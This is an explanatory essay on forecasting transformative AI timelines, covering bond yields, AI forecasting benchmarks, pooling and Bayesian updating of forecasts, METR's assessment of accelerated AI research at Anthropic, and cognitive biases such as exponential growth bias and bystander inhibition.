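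Insiders can also be honestly mistaken. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which METR gave experienced programmers the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but believed they had worked 20% faster. Tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to prefer measurements over an engineer's impression that everything has sped up.

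People's beliefs also affect where they choose to work. Someone who expects AGI in three years is more likely to join an AI company or a safety group than someone who considers it hype. If nearly everyone at such an organisation has short timelines, this may partly reflect who applied. Critics face a similar pressure, because a person known for dismissing AI gets invited to do so again and would damage their reputation by changing sides.

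Safety campaigners have reasons to pick examples that suggest urgency. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast but not their excessive optimism about climate technology. It also notes that Metaculus's date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. The campaigners decline to give a date. They are right that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away, but they can't build a track record on this question without giving dates.

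A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check someone's claim, but it isn't enough to reject it. Company leaders probably had the strongest such motive, yet according to Todd their forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who had little to gain either way.

### What interest rates can reveal

Bond traders lose money when they are wrong, so their prices might contain a more careful forecast. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases, lenders should demand a higher *real interest rate*, meaning the rate after inflation. A standard formula is

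r = ρ + γg

where r is the real rate, ρ is people's impatience (including the yearly risk of death), g is the growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. When the three economists first published the argument in early 2023, ten-year US inflation-protected bonds yielded less than 2%. They concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI in the coming decades.

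A modest probability of transformative AI would have a much smaller effect on interest rates. Suppose lenders think there is some chance that money repaid in ten years will be worthless to them because they will be dead or extremely rich. To make up for a 50% chance of this, they need to be repaid twice as much in the other half of cases, which adds 7.2 percentage points a year to the interest rate. A 20% chance adds 2.3 points, and a 10% chance adds 1.1. Yields below 2% are therefore hard to reconcile with traders believing in a 50% chance, but a one-point effect could easily be hard to distinguish from the effects of budget deficits and central bank policy.

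Critics reply that a trader who bets on higher rates makes money only if other traders come to agree while money still matters. The economists answer that a believer can also borrow cheaply and spend the money now, but most people can't borrow much against a future they may not live to see. The people with the shortest timelines may also control too little money to move the market. The critics' most interesting reply is that expecting AI could push rates down by making people save more. Workers who fear losing their wages need savings, and anyone who thinks that owners of capital will take most of the gains has a reason to buy capital beforehand.

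In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. On the simple theory, this means traders came to see explosive growth or extinction as less likely, which seems an odd reaction to better AI. More saving could also explain the fall. A forecaster can reasonably take low rates as a sign that most investors aren't expecting an upheaval, but nobody understands the relationship between yields and investors' expectations well enough to turn a bond yield into a probability.

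### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts cheaply too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance of halving respiratory infections by 2040. It gave 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

Whether AI systems forecast as well as the best humans is in dispute. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting. In July 2026, the Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters'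 median on questions from prediction markets. If that counts as matching them, it came earlier than expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a February survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the test's human benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions once, in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The Institute adjusts for how hard the questions are, but admits that the comparison gets less reliable over time. It also thinks its results fit parity better than an AI lead, and plans a new round with human forecasters. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound.

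A more serious problem is that forecasters on this test can see the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entries, calculates that submitting the price shown would score about 71 on the test's index, where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 50. The test's own baseline models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the human superforecasters, who also saw the prices, came closest.

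An AI forecast may mostly restate a human crowd's forecast, so someone who averages it with the market price could be counting the same opinion twice.

Questions about AGI also differ from the ones on which people have tested these systems. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. The blog's author supports such a treaty and didn't accept the answers because he thought the question was too unusual, but he admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they conflicted with his worldview. A forecaster can avoid the same embarrassment by deciding, before seeing an AI's answers, which questions to trust it on. Questions that resolve within a year and resemble many past ones are the safest choice.

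### Putting the forecasts together

Before she combines other people's forecasts, the forecaster has to convert them into forecasts of the same event. In the earlier income example, a 40% chance of a SAR by the end of 2029 meant only a 20% chance of TED-AI. She should also check whether each forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and remember that survey answers change with the wording of the question.

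Suppose that after these conversions she has five forecasts for TED-AI by the end of 2029: 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The median is 10% and the ordinary average is 21%. A third option is to average the log odds. She converts each probability p into

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

then takes the mean of the five values, which is −1.90, and converts it back with

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

This gives 13%.

The methods react differently to extreme forecasts. If the most sceptical person says 0.1% instead of 2%, the median stays at 10% and the ordinary average hardly moves, but the log-odds average drops to 7.6%. That drop is reasonable if the sceptic has strong evidence for 0.1%, and a mistake if he only meant "very unlikely". The median is safer when she doesn't know how carefully people chose their numbers, but averaging log odds makes better use of forecasters who can tell 2% from 0.1%.

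Counting copied opinions can distort a combined forecast more than using the wrong formula. Suppose three newsletters repeat the 60% forecast and she counts each one. The median of the eight numbers is then 45%, and the log-odds result is 26%, even though there is no new evidence. She should trace each number to its origin and count each origin once. Partial copying is harder to correct for. Many forecasters look at METR's chart, and five who rely on it should count as fewer than five independent opinions.

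Her own 23% relies on that chart too. If she gives her forecast the same weight as the combined 13%, averaging the log odds produces about 17%. She could reasonably stay closer to 23% if she can name something the others missed.

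## Revising a forecast when news arrives

Soon after making a forecast, a forecaster will read news that seems to warrant changing it. METR's findings about Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, seemed to many people to be such news. Within a week, the AI Futures Project was predicting a SAR in 2027. Mowshowitz hardly changed his mind after reading the same findings. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, helps explain how both reactions could be reasonable.

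### Bayes' rule in odds

The rule is simplest in odds. A 20% chance, or 4 to 1 against, is written here as 1:4. When news arrives,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the news if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose that in October a forecaster gave a 20% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027. She thinks METR had an 80% chance of finding a doubled pace of progress if a SAR is that close, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the finding moves her odds from 1:4 to 4:4, which is 50%. If she had put the second probability at 40%, the ratio would be 2, and she would end at 2:4, or 33%.

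Counting cases shows why this works. In 100 imagined versions of the world, 20 get a SAR by the deadline, and METR finds a doubling in 16 of those 20. The other 80 don't get a SAR by the deadline, but METR finds a doubling in 16 of those too. Once she learns about the doubling, she knows she is in one of these 32 worlds, half of which get a SAR by the deadline.

People tend to skip the second probability. A doubled pace fits with a SAR being a year away, but it could also occur if AI doubles the speed of research and then stalls until 2035. She has to decide how likely that outcome is.

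Two people can update correctly on the same news and still disagree. With a likelihood ratio of 4, someone who started at 2% ends at about 8%, while someone who started at 50% ends at 80%.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

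METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate in March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It also found that no bottleneck would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

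Whether progress is "twice as fast" depends on how one measures it. METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's earlier study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), instead used "effective compute", which is how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a new model using the older model's algorithms. A company could double its pace on one of these measures but not the other.

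The biggest limitation is that outsiders can't see most of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

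Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, but outsiders still can't easily weigh the hidden evidence.

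The forecaster can include this doubt in her likelihood ratio. Suppose she sees a 30% chance that the finding is an artefact, and that in this case METR was as likely as not to report a doubling, however close a SAR is. Her 80% becomes

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

and her 20% becomes 29% by the same method. The ratio falls from 4 to about 2.4, and she ends at 38% instead of 50%.

### Whether progress doubled

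The doubling is hard to see in the models Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at those could reasonably conclude that progress was steady apart from a one-time jump with Claude Mythos. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

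Toby Ord reads the same scores differently, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers his reading the strongest objection she has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for this, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, but just the part that Anthropic didn't redact.

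METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic had been lagging and then caught up, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's other choices of method.

The benchmarks could mislead in either direction. They consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers, so they may overstate progress on ordinary work. They can also miss real advances. Rodriguez notes that AI's mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has started to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

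A reader who can't see the redacted evidence has good reason to estimate the speed-up at somewhat below 2. But 1.4 is still a considerable acceleration, and it is well within METR's range.

### What people report about their own speed

Before deciding how much of the speed-up came from AI, a forecaster needs to know how far to trust employees who say AI makes them faster. METR has been collecting evidence on this since its 2025 trial of programmers, who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Before they started, they predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and their estimate barely changed after they did the work.

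METR's *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a follow-up with newer tools. Programmers who had been in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

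Surveys give much higher figures. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the programmers in the trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups were doing different work, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason for caution.

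Anthropic's staff reported the largest gains. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees using the best internal model claimed that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for problems including its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

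Even if "12 times" is accurate, the overall speedup could be much smaller. If AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at half of her work and doesn't help with the other half, she finishes everything in 54% of the time it used to take, so she is only 1.8 times as fast overall.

Another approach starts from something the company can count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful when an AI writes it. Others at METR disagree with him, and he mentions that Claude checked the mathematics but no human besides him did.

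### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. According to Rodriguez, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but couldn't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits the idea that AI caused it, since the speed-up began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

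Lifland and colleagues translate METR's estimates into a pace of progress 1.7 times the historical rate because of AI alone. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate of 1.9 to 1 gives almost the same figure, 1.72. Lifland and colleagues stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't grow when people work faster.

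In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli discusses a model by Greenblatt in which AI must make researchers seven times as fast to raise the overall pace to about 1.6 times the old rate. Tadepalli had accepted METR's conclusion and written an explainer that largely supported it, but he changed his mind when he considered what a sevenfold speed-up would imply. It would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI.

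These numbers fit a rule in which a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. Under this rule, a company that keeps one researcher in 50 slows down by a factor of √50, or about seven. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up by a factor of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3.

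Tadepalli's comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI's researchers may benefit less from AI than Anthropic's do, and GPT-5.2 was already helping them, so 1.3 is not the full effect of AI. But GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, soon after Anthropic's acceleration began, so it is a reasonable baseline for measuring the change since. At speed-ups of this size, the model predicts that AI raises the overall pace by only 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly higher.

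He thinks computing power for experiments could explain much of the rest. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, it makes sense to let them run more experiments, so he would find it strange if Anthropic hadn't increased experiment compute faster than before. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would raise the pace of progress to 1.24 times the old rate.

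Multiplying this by 1.11 for the help from AI gives about 1.4, which matches Ord's estimate but is well short of 1.9. Tadepalli's explanation is enough if Ord is right about the scores, but it needs larger effects from experiments or from AI if METR is right.

The cause matters for extrapolation because help from AI can grow with every new model, whereas a company eventually runs out of computing power to move from other work into experiments. The two causes are hard to separate when the company buys more computing power because AI has made its researchers more productive.

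Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, whose latest Gemini models have caught up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI on benchmarks. Six months earlier, Google's public models were far behind, and many people assumed the leaders' better internal models would keep them ahead. Google's progress would be surprising if having the best AI were already decisive in building the next one. Google may still be behind on unreleased models, but nobody outside the companies can check.

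### From faster research to superintelligence

METR studied whether AI is speeding up AI research, so its findings bear more directly on the date of a SAR than on the date of TED-AI. Tadepalli points out that many people with long timelines accept that AI research might soon be automated but doubt that a SAR would quickly become an expert at everything else. They think it would still need data from fields such as medicine or management, which takes time to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on this point. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position.

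A forecaster who treats the two milestones separately will therefore make a smaller update on TED-AI. The forecaster in the income example gave a SAR a 40% chance by the end of 2029 and TED-AI half that. If METR's findings have a likelihood ratio of 2 for the SAR, her 40% becomes 57%. If she still considers TED-AI half as likely, its chance rises from 20% to 29%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. She might raise it a little more because an earlier SAR leaves more time for TED-AI to follow before the deadline.

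### How much of it was news

Mowshowitz made only minor updates because he had already made major ones. He thinks anyone who makes a large update now is probably right to do so, but must have misjudged the situation before.

Much of the evidence was already public. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had argued that AI models were improving at an accelerating rate. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 later put the figure at 1.7. Someone who had taken all of this into account learned from METR that the figure was probably closer to 1.9, and that an outside group had reached this estimate and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

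The more someone expected the news, the less it should move her. The chance that a SAR arrives *and* METR finds a doubling can't be greater than the chance that a SAR arrives. Her new probability therefore can't exceed

old probability ÷ probability she gave the news in advance

The table shows what this means for someone who starts at 20%.

| Chance she gave the news in advance | Highest new probability | Highest likelihood ratio |
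|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 4 |
| 60% | 33% | 2 |
| 80% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 22% | 1.1 |

These are upper limits. News can be very surprising and still have a likelihood ratio of 1, if it is equally surprising whether or not the claim is true.

Mowshowitz is too hard on people who were surprised. Someone who gave a doubling a 30% chance hasn't necessarily made a mistake when it happens, because events with a 30% chance should happen 30% of the time. METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. People also easily convince themselves afterwards that they saw something coming, so a claim to have expected the news is most convincing when the person wrote down the prediction beforehand.

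In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explained why he doubted a fourfold gain in productivity and committed to shortening his timelines radically if he came to believe it. He expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After METR's report, he said that he had been seriously wrong and called this a big update towards superintelligence within one or two years. Because he wrote down his reasoning beforehand, readers can see what he expected and why the news changed his mind, even if they disagree with the size of the update.

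Later stories about the same findings deserve very little weight. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold of two years of progress in one year in July. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it has crossed the threshold. The filing is useful confirmation that the company agrees, but it presumably draws on much of the same internal data. A forecaster who doubled her odds for each of these documents would go from 20% to 67% on what is largely one piece of evidence.

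### Updates that a forecaster can see coming

If a forecaster will raise her probability after one result, she has to lower it after the opposite result. In the example with a ratio of 4, METR finds a doubling in 32 of the 100 imagined worlds, and she moves to 50%. In the other 68 worlds it doesn't, and only four of those have a SAR, so she should move to 6%. Her average belief after the report is

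0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 6% = 20%

which is where she started. This is always true. If she expected to believe 30% on average next month, she would already have reason to believe 30% today.

She can also use it to check her own reaction. Anyone who went from 20% to 50% in November can ask whether they would have dropped to about 6% if METR had found no doubling. If they would have stayed near 20% because "it's only one report", they are treating the evidence as strong only when it raises their forecast.

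The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this idea to feelings as well as numbers. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he asks how worried people will be when they can see very advanced AI up close, and argues that they should be correspondingly worried now. He had noticed that impressive new models made the danger feel more real to him, even when he had already expected such progress. His explicit forecast hadn't been wrong about the models, but he had never really believed it at a gut level.

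A person at 20% might misuse this argument by saying, "I know I'll be at 60% eventually, so I should go there now." If her 20% is sound, the chance that she will ever reach 60% is at most 20 ÷ 60, or one in three. If she is confident that good evidence will take her to 60%, then 20% is too low. If she only expects the next product launch to frighten her, she has no reason to move early, because her fear isn't evidence about AI.

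A forecast for an event with a deadline can also drift in a predictable direction without any error. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening this year, spread evenly over the months. If it hasn't happened after six months, the chance for the rest of the year is about 11%. The forecaster knew in January that she would probably lower her forecast by July. But there was also a 10% chance that the event would happen by then and raise her forecast to 100%, which exactly balances the likely decline.

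### A test for moving too much or too little

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this principle into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure how much a belief moves by adding up its squared changes:

movement = Σ (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)²

One measure of a forecast's uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. It is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who updates correctly, the expected movement in the forecast, measured as the sum of squared changes in p, equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

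People should change their minds a lot only if they are, on average, becoming more certain. To see why, let p be today's belief and q tomorrow's, and measure the uncertainty in p as p − p². Since the average of q is p, the average of (q − p)² equals the average of q² minus p². The expected reduction in uncertainty is (p − p²) minus the average of (q − q²), which also equals the average of q² minus p² because the average of q cancels against p.

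Suppose a forecaster's probability for some event goes from 30% to 10%, 45%, 20% and then 60%.

| Belief | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | – | 0.2100 |
| 10% | 0.0400 | 0.0900 |
| 45% | 0.1225 | 0.2475 |
| 20% | 0.0625 | 0.1600 |
| 60% | 0.1600 | 0.2400 |

Her total movement is 0.385, but her uncertainty has risen by 0.03. Complete certainty would have reduced her uncertainty by only 0.21, so she seems to be giving too much weight to whatever she read last.

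But one path proves very little, because the two quantities only have to match on average. The news may really have reversed several times. Expected movement from a starting belief of 30% can't exceed 0.21, so the chance of movement of 0.385 or more is at most 0.21 ÷ 0.385, or about 55%. The true chance may be far lower, but this limit alone doesn't make her path suspicious. She would learn more by adding up movement and uncertainty reduction over a few dozen unrelated questions. If total movement is still almost double the total reduction, she is probably overreacting.

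The test can also reveal underreaction. Someone who goes from 50% to 99% by adding one point every week accumulates only 0.005 of movement, while their uncertainty falls by 0.24. Each step looks careful, but after a few months they should have noticed that they kept revising in the same direction.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times since *AI 2027*, and reports of these changes often confuse one milestone with another. The table separates the milestones, with "Coding" standing for the automated coder.

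| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding | March 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario |
| April 2025 | SAR | Late summer 2027 in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Coding | About three years later than in the Project's previous model |
| April 2026 | Coding | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
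| November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The first two rows are dates in a story, not medians. The forecasters had expected coding automation somewhat after 2027. In December 2025 they moved the expected date later, and in April they began moving it earlier again. A reader who compares the scenario's "2027" with the "2027" of November 2026 might wrongly conclude that they have returned to their original forecast.

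The Project made the December change partly because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. METR's report was evidence about that speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up is now five months ahead of the scenario. Under their most aggressive model, from less than three months earlier, a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November had less than a 4% chance. A forecaster who changed nothing after such a miss would be ignoring the evidence.

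The size of the change is harder to judge. Suppose Kokotajlo had given a SAR before 2028 a 30% chance in August and now gives it 55%. That would require a likelihood ratio of about 3, which is reasonable for evidence this surprising. Someone who had been at 10% would need a ratio of 11 to reach 55%, which is much harder to justify from a heavily redacted report. The Project's members started with different timelines but all now consider a SAR likely in 2027. Evidence alone normally leaves people about as far apart in odds as they were before, so the members may also have persuaded one another with arguments that go beyond METR's findings.

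They used several methods to reach their new dates.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Old model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

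The apparent agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods didn't overlap. The first two rely on METR's estimates, the third on Anthropic's assessment of itself, and the fourth on the kind of self-report that METR considers weak. The February date is the least convincing, because the forecasters took a model that had just failed badly, kept the few runs that happened to match the new data, and used those to predict what happens next. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-times speed-up in May, the date moved later.

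Someone who had believed the old model should also have doubted METR's finding more. Suppose there was a 4% chance that the speed-up would really be this large, and that METR had a 90% chance of reporting it if it was and a 10% chance of reporting it by mistake if it wasn't. After the report, the odds that the speed-up is real are

(0.04 × 0.90) : (0.96 × 0.10) = 0.036 : 0.096

or a 27% chance. The Project's forecasters could answer that they never trusted their model as much as that 4% implies, and that a result like this is a better reason to doubt the model than the measurement. That is a fair answer, though it also means that the new version of the model deserves less trust.

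They published their post five days after METR's, warning that they had written it quickly and might have made errors. Tadepalli took another 12 days and became more sceptical, and also complains that people's updates have been suspiciously one-sided. A forecaster with no urgent decision to make could have written down a provisional number on 5 November and waited two weeks for objections before relying on it.

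The SAR forecast seems a defensible response to surprising evidence, though it may be a year earlier than the public part of that evidence supports. The 35–65% probability for TED-AI is more likely to be an overreaction, because it requires a SAR to arrive in 2027 and then master nearly every other kind of expert work before the year ends.

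## Pressures toward complacency

The AI Futures Project may have overreacted in November, but many other people barely reacted. Some, like Mowshowitz, had already taken the evidence into account. Others may have discounted it for reasons unrelated to its strength, such as misjudging how quickly things grow or not wanting to look foolish. These pressures may help explain why forecasters have often underestimated AI, although the forecasting records don't show which pressures mattered.

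### Growth that looks slower than it is

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. If the growth continued, the answer would be about 22,000. In experiments of this kind, it wasn't unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

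People tend to treat exponential growth as if it were linear, which the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman called *exponential growth bias*. In their 2009 study of American households, people with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics have it.

In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. In two further studies, giving people simple help with the arithmetic reduced this underestimation and increased support for social distancing.

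The way a question presents growth also affects how much people underestimate it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated how far a disease would spread in 30 days, starting from 974 cases. The correct answer was about a million. Those who read that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000. Those who read that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate, gave a median of 256,000. The share who showed the bias was 90% in the first group and 67% in the second.

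Knowing that people tend to underestimate exponential growth does little to prevent the mistake. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of one group and 91% of another expected other participants to underestimate the number of cases, but they still underestimated it themselves.

Suppose an AI time horizon has just doubled from 8 to 16 hours in four months. Someone who expects it to gain another eight hours every four months will predict 64 hours in two years. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 1,024 hours. Counting doublings avoids this mistake, and so does a logarithmic chart, on which equal steps represent equal multiples. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people predicted much more accurately from logarithmic charts.

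But the bias is to underestimate how large something will become if its growth continues, and Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments don't show whether growth will continue. A sceptic who expects AI progress to slow because companies will run short of electricity may be wrong, but she isn't showing this bias.

### Expecting an ordinary day

*Normalcy bias* is the tendency to interpret signs of disaster as part of an ordinary day. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes an experiment in which a bus stopped in a tunnel and smoke began to surround it. The passengers talked about the smoke but stayed in their seats. A siren alarmed all of them, but they didn't get up. The first nine left only after a recorded voice told them to go to the emergency exit, and the next few followed 23 seconds later. They knew they were taking part in an evacuation study,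 so some may have been waiting for instructions.

*Optimism bias* concerns a person's own chances. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones, which can't be true of a class as a whole.

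Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that this method can make perfectly accurate people look optimistic. Suppose that 5 students in 100 will get some disease, and that all 100 know which 5. The 95 healthy students correctly mark their risk as slightly below average, or −1 on a scale from −3 to 3. The other five mark 3, because the scale goes no higher. The average answer is −0.8, even though nobody has made a mistake. Harris and Hahn's criticism weakens the evidence from this kind of comparison, but it doesn't show that people have no optimism bias.

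Weinstein's finding is relevant to a translator who expects AI to replace most translators but not her. It is less relevant to predictions about whether transformative AI will arrive, because that would affect everyone, including her.

### Claims that sound absurd

In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues to keep research on uranium secret, in case Germany used it to build a bomb. By Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi's response was "Nuts!" Fermi thought there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't a remote possibility if they might die of it. Fermi produced a chain reaction himself in December 1942.

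Fermi's 10% estimate may have been reasonable. His mistake was to treat a 10% chance as too small to act on, which is easier to do when the possibility also sounds ridiculous.

Most claims that sound absurd are false, and nobody has time to investigate them all, so rejecting them usually works. But whether a claim sounds absurd depends partly on what the listener is used to. Gary Marcus called the story in *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo" and compared it to a Netflix thriller, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The comparison is a fair reminder that detailed stories seem more likely than they are. But resembling a thriller doesn't make the events less likely, and the comparison doesn't show that any step in the story is impossible.

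A forecaster can restate a claim in dull language and see whether her estimate changes. She may react quite differently to "machines will take over science" and "by 2029, an AI company would rather lose its researchers than its software", though the second is close to the definition of a SAR.

### The smoke-filled room

People also judge danger by watching each other. In Latane and Darley (1968), *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, smoke entered a room through a vent while participants filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers waited to see who would report it.

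| People in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% reported the smoke |
| One participant and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% reported it |
| Three participants | Someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups |

At least one person reported the smoke in 38% of the groups of three. If each member had behaved as they would alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or 98%.

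Participants who hadn't reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a gas to make them tell the truth. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

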